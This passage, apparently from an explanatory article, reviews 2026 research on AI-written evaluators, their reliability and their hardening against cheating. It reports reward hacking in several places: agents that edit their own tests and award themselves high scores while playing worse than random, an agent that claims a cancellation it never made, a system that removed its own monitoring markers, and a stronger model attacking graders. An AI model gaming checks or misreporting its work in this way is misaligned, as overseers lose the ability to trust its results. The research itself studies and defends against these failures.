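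*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Veritas, tested how well 19 models write evaluators for 222 tasks. The evaluators were run on 4,993 hidden attempts of known correctness. Those written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of the wrong attempts but accepted only 67.4% of the correct ones. The other models' evaluators also rejected wrong attempts more reliably than they accepted correct ones.

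Most of these false rejects came from evaluators that failed every attempt at their task, even correct ones. In one banking task, the evaluator's list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up, so it rejected all nine correct attempts. The agent had tested its evaluator before submitting it, but its trial solution left out the same look-up and didn't pass anyway. In half of the 16 faulty evaluators that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the agent had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed, and in the other half it had never seen a correct solution pass.

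An evaluator that rejects every solution can't accept a wrong one, but the loop learns nothing from that task. Running one correct solution would expose the fault, but if nobody has one, a broken evaluator looks the same as a very hard task.

### How Veritas works

Veritas is the open-source coding agent OpenCode with three additions. The agent works in the task's starting environment and reads the task description, but it has no access to solutions, official tests or earlier attempts.

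The first addition is a list of the evidence the evaluator will receive. For a customer-service task, this is the conversation and the database before and after it. For a command-line task, it is only the final state of the files. Every check must use evidence from this list. If nothing in the list can show whether an attempt met a requirement, the agent must leave that requirement unchecked rather than invent a substitute.

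The next addition is a library of 19,603 rules, stored as files the agent can search. Nearly all concern finance or law, with 698 on banking operations and 77 on airlines. The agent writing the evaluator consults the library only when the evaluator will receive a record of the attempting agent's actions and messages, and it uses only the rules that fit the task.

One airline task shows why such rules matter. A customer with silver membership wanted to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket, but the task didn't state the allowance. Claude Code, working without the library, looked through past basic-economy bookings, found none with bags and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its evaluator therefore rejected a correct booking with one bag. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a rule that gave silver members two bags in ordinary economy and correctly inferred,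 partly by guessing, that basic economy would allow one.

The last addition is a set of nine authoring principles, which are the same for every benchmark:

1. Work out what the task requires from the task itself, without a reference answer.
2. Judge results that anyone can observe, and ignore how the code achieves them.
3. Fail an attempt that does nothing, does only part of the work or fakes it.
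4. Pass a correct attempt even if its wording, order or format is unexpected.
5. Never write an evaluator that always gives the same verdict.
6. Don't use the network or look for official answers.
7. Tolerate missing or malformed input, and always deliver a file.
8. Use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong.
9. Before finishing, check that the file is in the right place, loads and contains the required function.

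The eighth principle helps reconcile the third and fourth. For example, if a program is supposed to fail with an error, the evaluator can check the type of error and ignore the exact message.

After the agent writes the evaluator, a separate program probes it. If the evaluator crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as an environment where no work has been done, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the probe. The probe has no correct solution to try, so it can catch an evaluator that is too lenient but not one that rejects everything.

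### Why the final state outranks the agent's account

The agent being tested can write "the booking is cancelled" without cancelling anything, and only the database shows whether it did. Veritas therefore tells the agent writing the evaluator to check requirements against the final database state wherever possible. The evaluator uses the conversation only to check things that leave no trace in the database, such as whether the tested agent explained a fee.

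Zhang, Bai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank customer who asks about a rebate. The agent has to verify her identity, which adds a record to the database. They took a successful run and deleted only the call that adds the record. Plain OpenCode's evaluator accepted the altered run because the agent had asked for identity details and the customer had given her date of birth. Veritas's evaluator rejected it because the record was missing from the database.

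This is the same principle as keeping a log outside the agent's reach, which would have caught the Darwin Gödel Machine version that removed its own markers. It works only if the agent can't write false records directly into the database.

### Certifying the reference verdicts

To grade Veritas, the researchers compared its evaluators' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official evaluators. Official evaluators have faults too, as SWE-bench's tests do, so the researchers first checked each one with attempts whose correctness they knew. They built these mostly by altering a reference solution, for example by leaving out a step. A task could pass up to five checks:

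| Check | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The official evaluator accepts the reference solution | A broken environment or test |
| It accepts some attempts and rejects others | A constant verdict |
| Deleting any one of its checks changes a verdict | Attempts too similar to exercise every check |
| A person resolves every unexpected verdict | A mislabelled attempt or a faulty evaluator |
| Three runs give the same verdicts | Randomness |

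Of the 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, only 89 passed. On 33 of the others, the official evaluator accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On the remaining 24, the correct response was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison.

The same method also exposed faults in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, where 27 of 82 official evaluators accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one. One compared five totals and gave full marks to a program that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

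Certification shows that an evaluator can tell apart the attempts the researchers built, but real agents may fail in other ways. On Terminal-Bench and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science, the researchers skipped two of the five checks, the deletion test and the repeated runs.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of verdicts on which two evaluators agree can be misleading. If 60% of attempts are wrong, an evaluator that rejects everything agrees with the official one 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

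$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}, \quad\text{where } C = vr + (1-v)(1-r).$$

Here $A$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, $C$ is the share expected by chance, $v$ is the share of attempts the new evaluator accepts, and $r$ is the share the official one accepts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the official evaluator accepts 40 of 100 attempts. The new one accepts 28 of those 40 and 4 of the other 60, so the two agree on 28 + 56 = 84 attempts. The new evaluator accepts 32 in all, so chance agreement is 0.32 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.536. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.66. An evaluator that rejects everything has observed and chance agreement of 0.60 each, so its kappa is 0.

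Zhang, Bai and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong. If the new evaluator crashed on ten attempts it would otherwise have judged correctly, four good and six bad, its kappa would fall from 0.66 to 0.44.

### Results against seven other tools

The researchers gave the same language model, GLM-5.2, to Veritas and to seven ordinary coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode without the additions. All of them got the same probe and the same chance to repair.

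| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best other tool | Plain OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Veritas came first on all four, but none of these leads is secure. On τ²-bench, two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.08, which is more than Veritas's lead over it. Comparing Veritas with the best of seven tools is a hard test, though, because the best score probably reflects some luck. Veritas scored 0.79 against 0.56 for plain OpenCode, a gap much larger than the noise and clearer evidence that the additions help.

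Some of that rise may be specific to τ²-bench. The library's airline rules came from other τ²-bench tasks, and its banking rules came from the benchmark's policy documents. Without the library, Veritas's kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.47. A company would have to supply its own rules to get a similar benefit. The team also designed Veritas using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, and added the two terminal benchmarks only after the design was final.

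The authoring principles mattered most. Without them, kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, well below plain OpenCode's score, because the agent used its extra information to write more checks and so rejected correct attempts more often.

With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat each model maker's own tool on all four benchmarks. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

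On Terminal-Bench, many tools lost points because they produced no working evaluator. Among the evaluators that were delivered, those from a tool called pi agreed best with the official verdicts, but pi left 67 of the 189 attempts without a verdict, so its kappa was only 0.05. Veritas left only 7 without a verdict. Its evaluators erred mainly by being too strict. They rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of damaged ones, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

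A mistaken rule in an evaluator rejects correct solutions systematically, so a loop can't get past it by retrying. Zhang, Bai and colleagues haven't yet used their evaluators inside an improvement loop, so nobody knows how much this strictness would slow one down.

### The loop that improved Veritas

The team also used a loop to improve Veritas itself. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed one edit to its instructions or settings. A mechanical filter rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark or used words from a reference solution. The loop ran the edited version on validation tasks and kept the edit if agreement with the official verdicts rose. Veritas couldn't change those verdicts, so they provided a fixed standard for judging edits.

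The loop kept four edits. Two, both proposed by a model, became the eighth and ninth authoring principles. The other two changed how Veritas delivers evaluators on benchmarks that aren't in the table.

The loop accepted the two principles in rounds 3 and 4, when an edit only had to raise average agreement without lowering it on any benchmark. The validation set included just 19 τ²-bench tasks, so the gains may have been partly due to luck. For the last seven rounds, the researchers required a statistically significant gain and a second run to confirm it, and no edit passed.

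### When agents grade themselves with their own tests

Without an external check, an agent can improve its score while its work gets worse. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, call the difference between the score and the quality of the work the verifier-deployment gap. In their July experiment, seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each agent could edit both its program and the tests that graded it. The researchers also measured each program's performance in games the agent never saw.

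All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-awarded score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs played worse than random button presses. Six of those 15 were on Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so they were only slightly worse than random. The hidden games also had altered controls, such as actions that sometimes repeat, which even a careful test author couldn't have foreseen. Part of the gap between self-awarded scores and actual play therefore comes from the changed conditions rather than from agents writing their own tests, but a program that can't beat random play still shouldn't receive a score near 1.

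Stricter rules for the agent's tests didn't help reliably. On Breakout, the researchers tried allowing only edits that made the tests harder, and separately requiring each program to beat a trivial one. Each rule gave worse results than no rule for four of the six models.

Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason why no rule based only on the agent's own evidence may be enough. If $\alpha$ is the false-reject rate and $\beta$ the false-accept rate, then

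$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV measures how different the evidence looks for good and bad candidates, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Suppose 90% of good programs and 80% of bad ones pass the agent's tests, and the loop sees only whether they passed. TV is then 0.1, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every program that passes gives exactly that, with 10% false rejects and 80% false accepts.

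The proposed remedy, SEAL, adds a small, fixed set of hidden games. In each round, SEAL plays the new program and the current one on these games and keeps the current one if the new one is clearly worse. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its program, so ten rounds need just ten yes-or-no answers from outside, though SEAL has to replay the games each time. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average final score on Breakout rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

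That comparison didn't give both methods the same number of proposals. When the researchers equalised the number for four models, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A third version, which kept the old program whenever the new one did worse on the agent's own tests, reached 13.9, so most of the gain in this comparison came from being able to go back to the old program. The hidden games added only a little. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) concludes that a loop should run without a person only if it keeps the old version and someone has measured how reliable the evaluator is.

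Telling the agent its audit scores after a rejection never improved the average result, and for one model the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, though individual runs varied widely. Yes-or-no answers reveal less than scores, but they could still reveal a lot over hundreds of rounds. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly objects that a hidden audit reused for many proposals needs a separate argument that its verdicts remain valid.

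The audit can also be wrong. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, while its score in the final hidden games had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. An update can change the conditions the program will face. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) gives the example of a lane change that alters how nearby cars move, which a test on recorded traffic would miss.

### Letting the evaluator change, with a fixed anchor

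An evaluator can improve during a search if something outside the search decides when to replace it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) builds such a system on the Huxley-Gödel search. It evolves coding agents alongside model reviewers that grade their patches. One reviewer grades all the patches for a stretch of the search. At the end, a new reviewer replaces it only if the new one does better on a fixed set of patches with known verdicts. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, since scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

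On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search whose evaluator never changed. These percentages are consistent with 23 and 21 tasks out of 28, so the lead may be only two tasks. DeepSWE's own tests also guided both searches, so the reviewers supplemented an existing evaluator rather than replacing it.

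### Weaker models that harden evaluators against stronger ones

An evaluator written today may later have to grade a more capable model. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a weaker model can prepare an evaluator for this. They first moved each evaluator into a separate sandbox that receives only the files needed for grading. GPT-5.6 Luna then ran up to 15 rounds of an attack-and-repair loop like the one used on KernelBench. A repair was kept only if it passed a review, the repaired evaluator still accepted known honest solutions, and a fresh agent could solve the task.

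Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attempted 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, both honestly and by cheating:

| Share of attempts that passed | Original | Separate sandbox | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with hints about known tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by a model that could read the evaluator | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

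The repairs made a large difference when the attacker couldn't read the evaluator, but a much smaller one when it could. The contrast was even sharper on KernelBench, where none of Opus 5's attacks without access to the code succeeded after the repairs, but 81.1% of its attacks with access did. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the evaluator's code secret. An agent that writes its own evaluator already knows the code, so it has the same advantage as an attacker with access.

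The checks on each repair kept the loop from making the evaluators too strict. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues removed the checks, the honest pass rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, while attacks by a model that could read the evaluator still succeeded 57.5% of the time.

The experiment included only tasks that Luna could solve itself, because the loop needs honest solutions to protect. A stronger model would be most useful on tasks the weaker model can't solve, but someone would have to supply honest solutions to those tasks another way.
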